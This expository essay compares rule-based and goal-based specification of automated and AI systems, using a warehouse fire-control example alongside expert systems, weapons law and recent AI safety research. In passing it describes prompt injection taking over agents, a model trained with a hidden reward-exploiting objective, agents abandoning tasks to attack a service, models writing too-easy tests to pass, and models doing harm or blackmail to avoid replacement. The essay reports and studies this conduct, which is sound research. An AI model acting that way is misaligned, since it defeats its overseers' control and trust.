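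But a pattern system can also cross-check. Apple's second hash, the drone's thermal camera and the warehouse's heat sensor each add a pattern that an engineer chose in advance. An agent with a purpose can also think of a check nobody planned, such as asking the theatre next door whether it is testing a smoke machine. This matters most against a new trick, before anyone has added a pattern for it.

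Extra checks don't protect equally against spoofing and evasion. Suppose a deceiver who tries to fool both the smoke and heat sensors succeeds with each one time in ten, independently of the other:

| When the sprinklers open | Spoofing succeeds | Evasion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both sensors respond | 1% | 19% |
| If either sensor responds | 19% | 1% |

If both sensors must respond, the thief has to fool both, but the arsonist needs to silence only one. If either is enough, the reverse is true. A system that weighs the consequences can do better than a fixed rule by treating a disagreement between the sensors as a reason to investigate. These figures also assume that the sensors fail independently, and the second sensor adds no protection if one simple trick defeats both.

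Checking has its own risks, because a deceiver may want the check to happen. One night in January 2025, Maurin's unit didn't know who held a trench near Pokrovsk. He pretended over the radio to be inside it and asked for help. Russian forces were listening and, as a careful agent would, sent someone to look. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, leaving a bunker to search the trench, so Maurin's unit learned that the Russians held it. In the same way, a thief might set off the smoke sensor to draw the guard away from the door. Maurin also suggests that a decoy that fools no one may still use up analysts' time, though he calls this a hypothesis.

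Each source an agent consults gives deceivers another way to mislead it, which is the main objection to relying on cross-checks. This objection is often weak for sources that only supply evidence. If an inventory entry is false, the agent can still check it against the camera, the thermometer and the guard, and a well-designed agent will give less weight to a source that conflicts with all the others.

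The objection is much stronger for sources that can contain instructions, because a planted instruction doesn't need the other sources to agree with it. If the agent reads 20 documents with injected text, and each has an independent 1% chance of taking over the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Reading 20 more documents to verify the first 20 would raise it to about 33% if they came from the same attacker. Once an attack has succeeded, the agent can't rely on its purpose to expose it, because the attacker has replaced that purpose. For example, an agent that has accepted a false order to shut off the water as its new task has no reason to send the guard to look for a fire.

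## What an auditor can check

An agent that has accepted a false order can't be relied on to report it, so someone outside the system has to be able to detect the order. A system's *auditability* is how well an outsider can predict what it will do and explain afterwards why it did it. Whether the system served its purpose is a separate question. The 10 kg mine is almost perfectly predictable, and an investigator can easily explain why it went off, but neither fact shows that it hit a soldier.

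How well an auditor can answer these questions depends on how the system works:

| | What will it do? | Why did it act? | Did it serve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Read the rules and work through how they interact | The log names the rule and the facts that matched it | Only if someone recorded the purpose elsewhere |
| Learned classifier | Test it | Replay the input with changes | Only if someone recorded the purpose elsewhere |
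| Explicit calculation of outcomes | Run it with its model and data | The log can include the estimates it compared | Compare results with the objective, and the objective with the purpose |
| Trained model pursuing an outcome | Test it | Study its records and internal workings | Compare results with the purpose, and infer what it is really pursuing |

### Match, select, fire

Rule-based agents are the best case for patterns, because people wrote every rule in a form that other people can read. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, describes a programming language for such systems. An OPS5 program has a list of condition-action rules and a *working memory* that stores the facts it currently has. Each fact has a number, and newer facts have higher numbers. The program repeats three steps:

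1. Match: find every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy.
2. Select: choose one of the matches.
3. Fire: carry out that rule's actions, which usually change the facts, and start again.

By default, the program discards any match that has already fired. It then compares the remaining matches by their newest fact, then their next newest, and so on. The match with the newer fact wins, and a match that runs out of facts first loses. If matches still tie, the one whose rule has more tests in its conditions wins, and if that also ties, the program chooses arbitrarily.

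Suppose the warehouse controller has two rules. *Open-sprinklers* opens the sprinklers if the smoke is above the threshold. *Ignore-dust* records a dust warning if the smoke is above the threshold and the sweeping machine is running. The owner means the second rule to be an exception to the first.

One evening the sweeping machine starts, which is recorded as fact 40. Its dust pushes the smoke reading over the threshold, which is recorded as fact 41. Both rules match, and the program selects *ignore-dust* because it uses both facts, so the controller records a warning. But the smoke reading is still in working memory. In the next cycle the program discards *ignore-dust* because it has already fired, leaving *open-sprinklers* as the only match, and the sprinklers turn on.

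Each rule looks sensible, and an auditor who knew only that the more detailed rule takes priority would have predicted a dry warehouse. To predict correctly, the auditor has to work through the cycle as well as read the rules. The owner can fix the mistake by adding "and the sweeping machine is not running" to *open-sprinklers*.

The mistake is much easier to find afterwards. With basic tracing switched on, OPS5 prints the name of each rule that fires and the numbers of the facts it matched:

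| Cycle | Rule | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *ignore-dust* | 41, 40 |
| 2 | *open-sprinklers* | 41 |

Another command shows which facts satisfy each of a rule's conditions, so an auditor can also find out why a rule did not fire. Some versions can rewind as many as 32 cycles and run again from there. The printed record of which rules fired is strong evidence about causes, because the program prints each rule's name as it fires the rule rather than reconstructing an explanation later.

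However, OPS5 rules can add new rules while the program is running. When they do, an auditor who approved the original list has approved only part of the program.

### A rule without its reason

MYCIN, a rule-based program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, could show why it was asking a question. If it asked whether a patient had weakened defences, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that used the answer. Typing "WHY" again showed the rule that used the first rule's conclusion, and so on up to the goal of identifying the organism causing the infection.

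In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey reports that he tried to teach medical students with these explanations and found that the explanations left out most of what students needed. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth. It could show that the rule had excluded the drug and that the patient was six, but it could not answer a further "WHY".

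MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children omits the reason for it, and that omission matters when following the rule would do harm. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill the child but the infection might. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide to break it. MYCIN could not, and an auditor with only the rules and the log would find that the program had worked correctly.

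MYCIN's rules attached a *certainty factor* to each conclusion, such as 0.4 for *E. coli* in certain meningitis patients taking steroids. According to Clancey, the factors in rules about causes generally reflected both how likely a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. If hospital records showed *E. coli* in only 10% of such patients, an auditor couldn't tell from them whether the 0.4 was a mistake or deliberate caution. Similarly, an auditor who finds only a smoke density in the sprinkler controller can't tell whether the threshold is out of date without knowing the $36,000 figure that the designer used to set it.

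Some of MYCIN's logic was in the order of the conditions within a rule. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule did not mark the age condition as a screening step. The order of the rules themselves often had no medical reason, because MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them.

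One remedy is to write the reasons down, but this can be difficult. Clancey built a program that explained 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules by relating each one to a stage of infection, such as how the bacteria entered the body. Reorganising the rules for a successor, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the original authors, and doctors often couldn't explain rules that they believed and followed.

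A recorded reason can also be wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat the glucose. Researchers have since discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember a useful sign. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, no longer treats a justification as objective proof that a rule is correct. He prefers a record of what was wrong with the previous version in practice, so that people can improve the next one. Even a program whose rules are all open to inspection needs testing on real cases. Clancey writes that, in hindsight, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find cases in the clinic that it couldn't handle.

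### Six thousand rules

The computer manufacturer DEC used a rule-based system called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how to fit the parts into cabinets. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* that it had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, about 1,000 when DEC's own staff could take over maintaining it, and 2,500 a few years later. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year.

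Any two rules may interact in a way that isn't apparent from either one alone, as the two sprinkler rules did. When the number of rules grew about eightfold, from 750 to 6,200, the number of pairs grew about 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19.2 million.

Most of those pairs of rules can never match at the same time, because XCON divided its work into steps. An auditor can therefore concentrate on rules within the same step. Notes from the University of Auckland translate one rule into approximate English. Its first condition is that the current step involves mounting options in containers, and a comment explains that this condition selects the group of rules that could apply. This condition organises the program, so a reader has to learn to distinguish it from conditions about the hardware, such as whether a disk fits in a cabinet.

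XCON's rules were readable, but mainly to people with about a year's training. Polit says that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers had developed XCON, before they could maintain it. DEC later trained people for such work with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

An audit would also go out of date quickly. Half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 60 a week, so an auditor who took three months to review the program would finish with nearly 800 rules out of date. XCON still performed satisfactorily at this stage, but DEC found it so hard to change that the company began writing a successor in a new language designed to be easier to maintain.

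### Finding the edge of a learned boundary

An auditor has to test a learned classifier to find out where its boundary lies, even if the developer publishes the written category behind it, such as the rules Anthropic rewrote for its biology safeguards. The boundary depends on a very large number of learned parameters, and reading them doesn't reveal which inputs fall on which side.

A simple calculation shows how much a clean test result proves. Suppose a smoke classifier misses a fraction *e* of fires. The chance that it detects all of *n* randomly chosen test fires is

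(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, the auditor finds the value of *e* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. If the classifier detects all of 3,000 fires, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000.

This conclusion holds only if the test fires are a random sample of the fires that will occur when the classifier is in use. Suppose one fire in 100 will start outside the loading bay, and the classifier misses all of those. A random sample of 300 fires would have a 95% chance of including at least one and revealing the problem. But if every fire in the owner's records started in the loading bay, testing on 300,000 examples from those records would not reveal it.

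After a mistake, the auditor can replay the input if the owner kept the footage and the exact version of the classifier. If painting the yellow doors grey in the image lowers the fire score from 97% to 4%, then the doors affected the score. This is weaker evidence than an OPS5 log because the auditor had to think of testing the doors, and other features may have mattered too.

In the Article 36 paper, Moyes expects a commander to know what will match a weapon's profile, including unintended objects, but not the sensor values that will set it off. Moyes wants the law to prohibit weapons that apply force under conditions nobody can effectively understand.

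Moyes would also prohibit weapons that can change their own target profiles. A commander who judges a profile before launch has not judged the one that the weapon develops an hour later. International law already requires states to review new weapons, and states generally agree that a significant change calls for another review. But Moyes sees a possible loophole, because a state could approve a weapon's ability to revise its own profile and then argue that no later revision counts as a change to the weapon. He does not object to people changing a profile between uses, as long as someone has approved the new one and the commander understands it.

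### Four requirements for weapons

According to the Lieber Institute, the June 2026 version of a diplomatic draft text on autonomous weapons requires a weapon's critical functions to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". Sari interprets this to mean that people may delegate part of verifying a target to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will do it and account afterwards for how it did.

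This covers what an auditor needs before and after an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the weapon serves its purpose. If the requirements apply only to the mechanism, a 10 kg mine could meet all four and still explode under a farmer.

A change to the wording partly closes this gap. In a United Nations transcript from a later session, a speaker introducing revisions to what appears to be the same provision says that "adequate" was removed because it was ambiguous. The revised text also requires a weapon's effects to be predictable, not only its operation. A mine's effects depend on who walks over it, so its user would have to know something about the people in the area as well as the fuze.

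The remaining terms are also hard to apply. At the same session, according to another United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate acknowledged that "predictable" and "explainable" mattered to several delegations but said it was difficult to use words with separate technical meanings. A learned profile might be statistically predictable, matching 98% of tanks, even though nobody can explain why it matched a particular one.

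None of this wording is binding. The drafts come from a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and an earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

### Checking a calculation of outcomes

The outcome version of the sprinkler system has a short objective, to minimise expected fire damage, but an auditor can't list what it would do in every situation. If its decision depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about the building, there are more than a trillion possible situations. Any of those facts might change the decision, whereas an auditor checking a pattern that uses only the smoke reading can ignore the others.

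After a fire, however, the outcome version can give the auditor more than a rule-based program can, if it records the estimates it compared. Suppose the arsonist has added the false inventory entry about the metal that burns more fiercely when wet, and the smoke reading then implies a 10% chance of fire. The log would contain these estimates:

- sprinklers shut: $200,000
- sprinklers open: $336,000

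An investigator can see that the system kept the sprinklers shut because it predicted that water would make the fire worse. It predicted this because the inventory listed metal in the bay, and a visit shows that the metal isn't there. Without the false entry, the estimate for opening the sprinklers would have been $56,000, so the entry caused the decision. MYCIN had no comparable record of the harm its tetracycline rule was meant to prevent.

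These estimates also help an auditor avoid judging a decision only by its result. If the inventory is correct and the chance of fire is still 10%, opening the sprinklers is the right decision, even though nine times out of ten there will be no fire and the owner will have $36,000 worth of wet stock. An auditor who looked only at results would count most of these correct decisions as mistakes.

A written objective also helps an auditor ask whether the system served its purpose, though the auditor has to check the objective itself. If the system minimises *recorded* damage, the auditor can compare the inspectors' figures with the insurer's or with a count of the stock. A growing difference would suggest that the system is shipping damaged goods before inspection or delaying inspection.

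### A model with a hidden objective

A trained language model may pursue an outcome that isn't written anywhere in its code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained such an objective into a model and tested whether auditors could find it.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit most of the biases, but held some back. The model also exploited the ones held back, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

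Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams, which could inspect the model's parameters and training data, found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking revealing behaviour and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

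This shows that an audit can uncover an objective that nobody told the auditors about. It is weaker evidence about objectives that arise by accident. The training data contained documents describing the biases, so searching the data could lead the teams towards the answer. If a model learned to score well with flawed graders without being trained on descriptions of them, there would be no such documents to find. The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show how much of the difference in their results was due to access. It is still a warning to outside auditors, who often have no more access than the fourth team had.

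Højmark and colleagues' experiments on reward-seeking required even deeper access, because they involved training copies of the model. An owner who rents a model from its developer usually can't do this, and has to rely on the developer or on an auditor the developer gives access to.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can look like the trace of a rule-based program. METR could tell from such records that the agents attacking Hugging Face recognised that they had left their assigned tasks. It might not have been able to tell this from the actions alone.

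OPS5 prints a rule's name in its log because it has selected that rule. A language model, however, produces its written reasoning by the same process as its answers, and the reasoning may not mention what decided the action. An auditor can treat the reasoning as a claim and look for other evidence that supports or contradicts it.

An auditor can change a single fact and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a customer-service model omits its rating link in 30 of 100 conversations with angry customers and in 5 of 100 otherwise identical conversations with friendly ones. Even if each omission looks like an oversight and the model's reasoning never mentions the customer's mood, the comparison shows that mood affects whether the model sends the link.

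When there are many agents, people can't read all of their records. METR's investigators used AI agents for much of the reading but often couldn't rely on them, so auditors who use AI have to check its work as well.

### Paying for the check before or after

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a *rule*, because legislators settle what it requires before anyone drives. A law against driving at an excessive speed is a *standard*, because a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create but less to interpret and apply. They therefore tend to be cheaper when the same kind of case comes up often, because lawmakers work out what the law requires once for all of those cases.

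A pattern specification resembles a rule, and an outcome specification judged by its results resembles a standard. Suppose experts charge $50,000 to write and approve a rule for a sprinkler controller. Each time the water comes on, checking whether the controller followed the rule costs $100. Without the rule, an investigator charges $2,100 each time to decide whether the controller acted sensibly. The rule saves $2,000 per case, so it pays for itself after 25 cases.

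Recovering the cost takes less than four months with the smoke detector that gave 88 false alarms a year. It takes 15 years with the heat sensor added, because the sprinklers then open only about five times in three years. But a company that could use the same rule in 300 such warehouses would recover the cost in less than three weeks.

Each rewrite of the rule restarts this calculation. If the stock changes so often that experts must revise the rule every year, a single warehouse with the heat sensor will never recover the $50,000. The calculation also assumes that a judgement made afterwards still comes in time to be useful. An investigation can improve the system's response to the next small fire, but it comes too late to save a guard who suffocated in carbon dioxide.

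Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content a court will supply later. A system trained on outcomes is like a driver who has to guess what speed a court will consider excessive.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates when a law gets its detail from how much detail it has. A rule can be crude, like the 10 kg threshold, or very elaborate, like XCON. Some objections to patterns apply only to crude ones, and a designer can answer those objections by adding conditions, though this can take a lot of upkeep, as it did with XCON.

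## Combining rules with goals

A designer can improve a crude rule by adding conditions or by pairing it with a goal. Most deployed systems combine rules with goals. A Waymo car drives to an address but stays stopped for a school bus, and Claude Fable 5 answers questions while classifiers check for questions it shouldn't answer. A rule can limit which plans a system may choose, block an action just before it happens, shape the reward during training, or be given to a model as text with an explanation.

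### A goal pursued within limits

A warehouse owner who wants little fire damage, but also wants staff to be able to get out quickly, can treat the damage as a goal and the escape routes as a limit. The usual way to write this is the *constrained* problem

maximise *J*_R(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*.

Here *J*_R(π) is the policy's average return, *J*_C(π) is its average total of some separately measured cost, and *d* is the most cost the designer will accept. A common training method turns the limit into a price λ and maximises

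*J*_R(π) − λ × (*J*_C(π) − *d*).

It raises λ while the cost is above *d* and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under *d*.

Closed fire doors slow both a fire and anyone trying to escape. Suppose that closing them only when the building is empty prevents $100,000 of damage a year. Closing them at any sign of trouble prevents $160,000, but leaves people working behind closed doors for 30 hours a year. If the owner allows 10 hours, the best permitted policy uses the second approach at random a third of the time, which prevents $120,000 of damage and leaves people behind closed doors for exactly 10 hours. The owner doesn't have to decide what an hour behind closed doors is worth, because the price settles at $2,000 an hour, where the two approaches are equally good (160,000 − 2,000 × 30 = 100,000).

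In tests on simulated robots by Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), training with such a penalty kept unsafe behaviour close to the limit but gave up some reward. An agent trained this way gains nothing by staying under a limit of 10 hours, so it uses all 10. The limit also applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 deaths a year permits a plan that kills one guard a century. A limit of zero would rule out every action with any risk of death, including leaving the sprinklers shut.

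Designers therefore often forbid particular actions instead. The main objection is that a strong optimiser will find the nearest harmful action that the rule doesn't name. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose the owner forbids the agent to release carbon dioxide while anyone is inside. Nitrogen also puts out fires without wetting the stock, and the ban doesn't change the reward, which still ignores suffocation, so releasing nitrogen is probably the next best plan.

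The owner could instead forbid an effect, such as lowering the oxygen level while someone is in the building. This would cover nitrogen, but it relies on sensors that can tell whether anyone is there. Or the owner could allow only the actions on a list. This would block nitrogen even if nobody had thought of it, but it would also block any useful action that nobody had thought to list. The objection is strongest against a list of bans on an agent that searches widely, and weakest against a short list of permissions.

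*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith and published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. It combines broad values with a few *hard constraints*, which restrict what Claude may do without giving it goals. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it has no duty to prevent one by any available means. Anthropic accepts the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's attack. In return, the constraints are predictable, and they can never conflict because Claude can satisfy all of them by refusing to act.

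This works less well for a fire system, because a controller that does nothing during a fire breaks no prohibition but lets the building burn down. Askell and Carlsmith also say that refusing too often has serious downsides, and they intend the constraints to decide only a small number of flagrant cases.

### Rules checked before each action

A language model may ignore a limit it learned in training or read in its instructions. Separate software can enforce the limit by checking each action before the agent carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such rules. This one is for a household robot:

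```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

When the robot is about to pour something, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The exclamation mark means "not", so the software stops the robot if the target isn't on the list. If the robot plans to find a mug, fill it, pick it up, find a laptop and pour, the software lets it find the laptop but stops it before it pours. A rule can also make the software ask the user for permission, carry out a set action, or have the model reconsider its plan.

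Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which fits the data if one excludes two categories in which the agent ran 58 programs, none of which contained the relevant flaw. The rules then flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

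The household robot had carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in some categories, but with the rules it carried out none in any of the ten. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in every 13 safe tasks it used to complete. The checks took a few milliseconds, while a typical programming task took 25 seconds.

The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risk categories they tested, so these good results apply to risks that somebody had already described. They don't show how the rules would handle a new kind of danger. For example, throwing a full mug at the laptop wouldn't trigger the rule about pouring, so someone has to think of throwing as well.

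Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations, while rules written by people prevented all eight. The paper describes a 95.56% result for the household robot as precision in one place and as the share of dangerous cases caught in another, so o1's mistakes are more informative than that score. When asked to protect sensitive files, o1 sometimes protected only those in its examples. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, it banned all pouring, including onto houseplants. For driving, it wrote a rule that made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

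In the warehouse, such a rule could make the agent wait for the guard to confirm that the building is empty before it releases any gas. The agent could still make any plan, but a mistaken or hijacked one would need the guard's agreement. The owner would have to weigh this protection against the time the guard takes to answer.

### Rewarding approved steps

A designer can also introduce rules earlier, through the reward. The grader scores only the result in *outcome supervision*, but scores each step in *process supervision*.

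In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school mathematics problems. Both methods produced about the same share of correct final answers, but models trained only with feedback on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. With feedback on steps, or a learned grader that imitated such feedback, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the previous best work. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems. They trained one grader on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and another on final answers, and used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the answer grader for 72.4%.

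A step in a proof is either valid or not. It is harder to judge a single step by an agent, because an innocent-looking action can prepare a later hack. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method for this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the discounted reward that follows it. Under MONA, each action earns only

*r*_I + *r*_A,

where *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

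Suppose that postponing an inspection costs the warehouse $500 today and lowers recorded damage by $20,000 at the next step. Under ordinary training with a discount factor of 0.9, postponing is worth 0.9 × $20,000 − $500 = $17,500, so the agent learns to postpone. Under MONA, an owner who sees no benefit in the delay gives no approval, so postponing is worth −$500 and the agent keeps the inspection on schedule. Repairing a faulty charger costs $300 today, but the owner expects the repair to save $4,000, so it is worth $3,700 and the agent does it.

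In one of MONA's experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA prevented this by not rewarding the test-writing step when the program later passed.

The method doesn't prevent hacks that pay off in a single step, which *MONA* describes as easier to deal with. It also limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see. If rearranging the stock would prevent fires but the owner doesn't understand why, the agent has no reason to try it. The owner must also decide on approval before seeing the results, because approving whatever turned out to lower recorded damage would bring back the incentive to postpone inspections.

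### Rules given with their reasons

Language models can read, so a developer can give them both a rule and its purpose, whereas MYCIN had only the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents that pair rules with their purposes, but the two companies disagree about how much to leave to the model's judgment.

Askell and Carlsmith list several advantages of fixed rules. People can predict what a model will do and recognise when it breaks a rule. They don't have to trust the model's good sense, and the model is harder to talk into behaving badly. But no set of rules anticipates every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose. A model that uses good judgement copes better with new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement, but think rules make most sense when mistakes are very costly,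 when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a model without firm commitments would invite manipulation.

They also worry about what a model learns from an unexplained rule. Suppose developers train a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might conclude that it is the sort of system that protects itself first, and behave that way in other situations.

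OpenAI relies more on written rules. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and if two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Even an implied request overrides a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Developers outrank users, so if a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the user should get one.

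OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a short list of goals such as "be helpful and safe" would not be enough, however capable the model. Intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value off against another, and with so little written down, people outside the model would have no boundaries to debate. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity as a company, but it deliberately doesn't give its models that goal, because it doesn't want them to pursue it autonomously and decide for themselves which instructions to obey.

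The two documents have more in common than this suggests. OpenAI explains many of its rules, asks models to follow their spirit as well as their wording, and accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters. Askell and Carlsmith limit the judgement they ask for. If Claude finds evidence during a task that its client is committing a huge fraud, they want it to raise concerns or decline to continue. They want it to avoid drastic action on its own, because it may lack context that would explain the evidence, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke a reaction.

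Written rules also need upkeep, as XCON's did. OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn this during training. An August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning training, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

### Whether the reasons help

Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models follow their companies' documents more closely than older ones. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations and had another model grade the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were everyday ones, with no attempts to trick the model and no agents acting on their own. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say*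 (2026) reports that researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and found that models trained on it broke them much less often than earlier models did. Neither study compared explained rules with unexplained ones.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained Qwen models (a Chinese open-weight family) on documents discussing a set of rules, and then on sample conversations that followed them. One version of the set contained only five rules. Another added the reasons for each rule, and a third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The researchers then made each model a company's email agent, let it discover that the company might replace it, and gave it a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

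Both additions reduced misbehaviour. The clearest difference was in how often a model twisted its own safety rules into a justification for doing harm:

| Version of the document | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The advantage over subrules can't come from length, since those two versions were equally long. But it was found for only one kind of bad reasoning in one family of tests, and it is small on Qwen 3. More detailed rules also helped, so a designer who can't explain a rule may still improve it by adding detail.

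Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the reasons given for a preference affect what a model learns from it. They trained two copies of a model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to American values. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin had been trained on rewards that fit two different goals. A stated reason can settle which goal a model learns in such cases, though a mistaken reason would presumably settle it just as firmly.

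Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a similar gain from giving reasons. Training on examples in which a model resisted temptations close to those in the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on the same responses, rewritten to include the model's reasoning about its values, lowered it to 3%. Conversations in which a model advised people on their ethical dilemmas worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the data, although they were much less similar to the test. These experiments compare examples with and without reasons, so they support explained rules only indirectly.

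Cho, Tice and colleagues report a contrary result in *Constitutional Midtraining*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution, and it resorted to blackmail in tests about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. Adding explicit passages of reasoning to the documents made little lasting difference, but the constitution already explains its rules, so this experiment only tested the effect of adding more reasons. More worryingly, after further training the improvement disappeared in tests where a user pushed back or two values conflicted. Those are the situations in which a designer would most want the model to retain the reasons for its rules.

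### Deriving rules from a stated goal

A designer can also start with the goal and work out which rules would achieve it, instead of explaining rules that already exist. Each rule then has a recorded purpose. The sprinkler threshold is a simple example. The owner can recalculate it whenever the costs change, provided somebody wrote down the formula.

Rehan and colleagues propose using a language model for goals without a formula. Given a goal, traffic laws and some physics, the model lists conditions that would help to achieve the goal, merges duplicates and translates the remaining conditions into logic. It then labels conditions as *necessary*, meaning that the goal fails without them, and sets of conditions as *sufficient*, meaning that together they guarantee the goal. The paper also describes a separate engine meant to reject rules that contradict existing ones or violate safety requirements,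 but reports no results for it.

The researchers tried the method with GPT-4o mini on two driving goals. For merging into heavy traffic, the model proposed eight conditions and reduced them to four, including a safe speed and enough distance from other cars. It labelled distance unnecessary when it checked each condition separately, but necessary when it removed conditions from the full set. Both checks address the same question, so one of the answers must be wrong.

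The model made a clearer mistake about keeping a constant speed on a motorway. Its output listed an attentive driver, a legal speed, good tyre grip and steady traffic as sufficient conditions. The list doesn't require a road free of obstacles, so a car following it could keep its speed with a fallen tree ahead. The derivation didn't prevent the error, but it made the error easy to find, because anyone can read the list and notice the omission. A larger model might make fewer errors, but people would still need to check the rules before a car used them.

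### A combination for the warehouse

The owner can use goals for some actions and rules for others. Closing doors, cutting power to a charger and sending the guard are easy to undo, so the agent can choose among them freely to keep damage low. It can't release gas without the guard's confirmation. The smoke-threshold controller stays in place as a backstop that the agent can't switch off, so smoke still triggers the water even if someone plants a false order in a delivery note.

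The backstop would make a fire worse when the owner is storing the metal that burns more fiercely when wet. Recalculating the threshold from the inventory every evening solves this problem, but it also lets the arsonist keep the sprinklers shut with a false entry. The owner can therefore have the guard look at the goods before any entry that would stop the water takes effect. Each visit costs $200 and the possible loss is $1,764,000, so the check is worth making if the chance that an entry is false and a fire follows is above about 1 in 8,800.

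The table lists the conditions behind these choices. When those conditions conflict, as they do for the metal, the owner has to combine forms or add a person.

| Condition | Form that suits it | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The action is easy to undo | A goal, with a free choice of actions | The agent closes doors and cuts power as it sees fit |
| The action is irreversible and waiting is safe | A fixed ban, or a rule that requires approval | No gas until the guard confirms that the building is empty |
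| The action is irreversible but so is waiting | A fixed trigger, with a threshold based on both costs | The sprinklers open above a 2% chance of fire |
| Someone may plant false evidence or orders | Rules that the agent and its documents can't change | The backstop ignores delivery notes, and the guard checks entries that would stop the water |
| Conditions change faster than people can rewrite rules | A goal, or a rule recalculated from one | The threshold follows the inventory every evening |
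| The result is easy to verify | Reward for the result | The agent earns reward when a heat camera and the guard agree that a fire is out |
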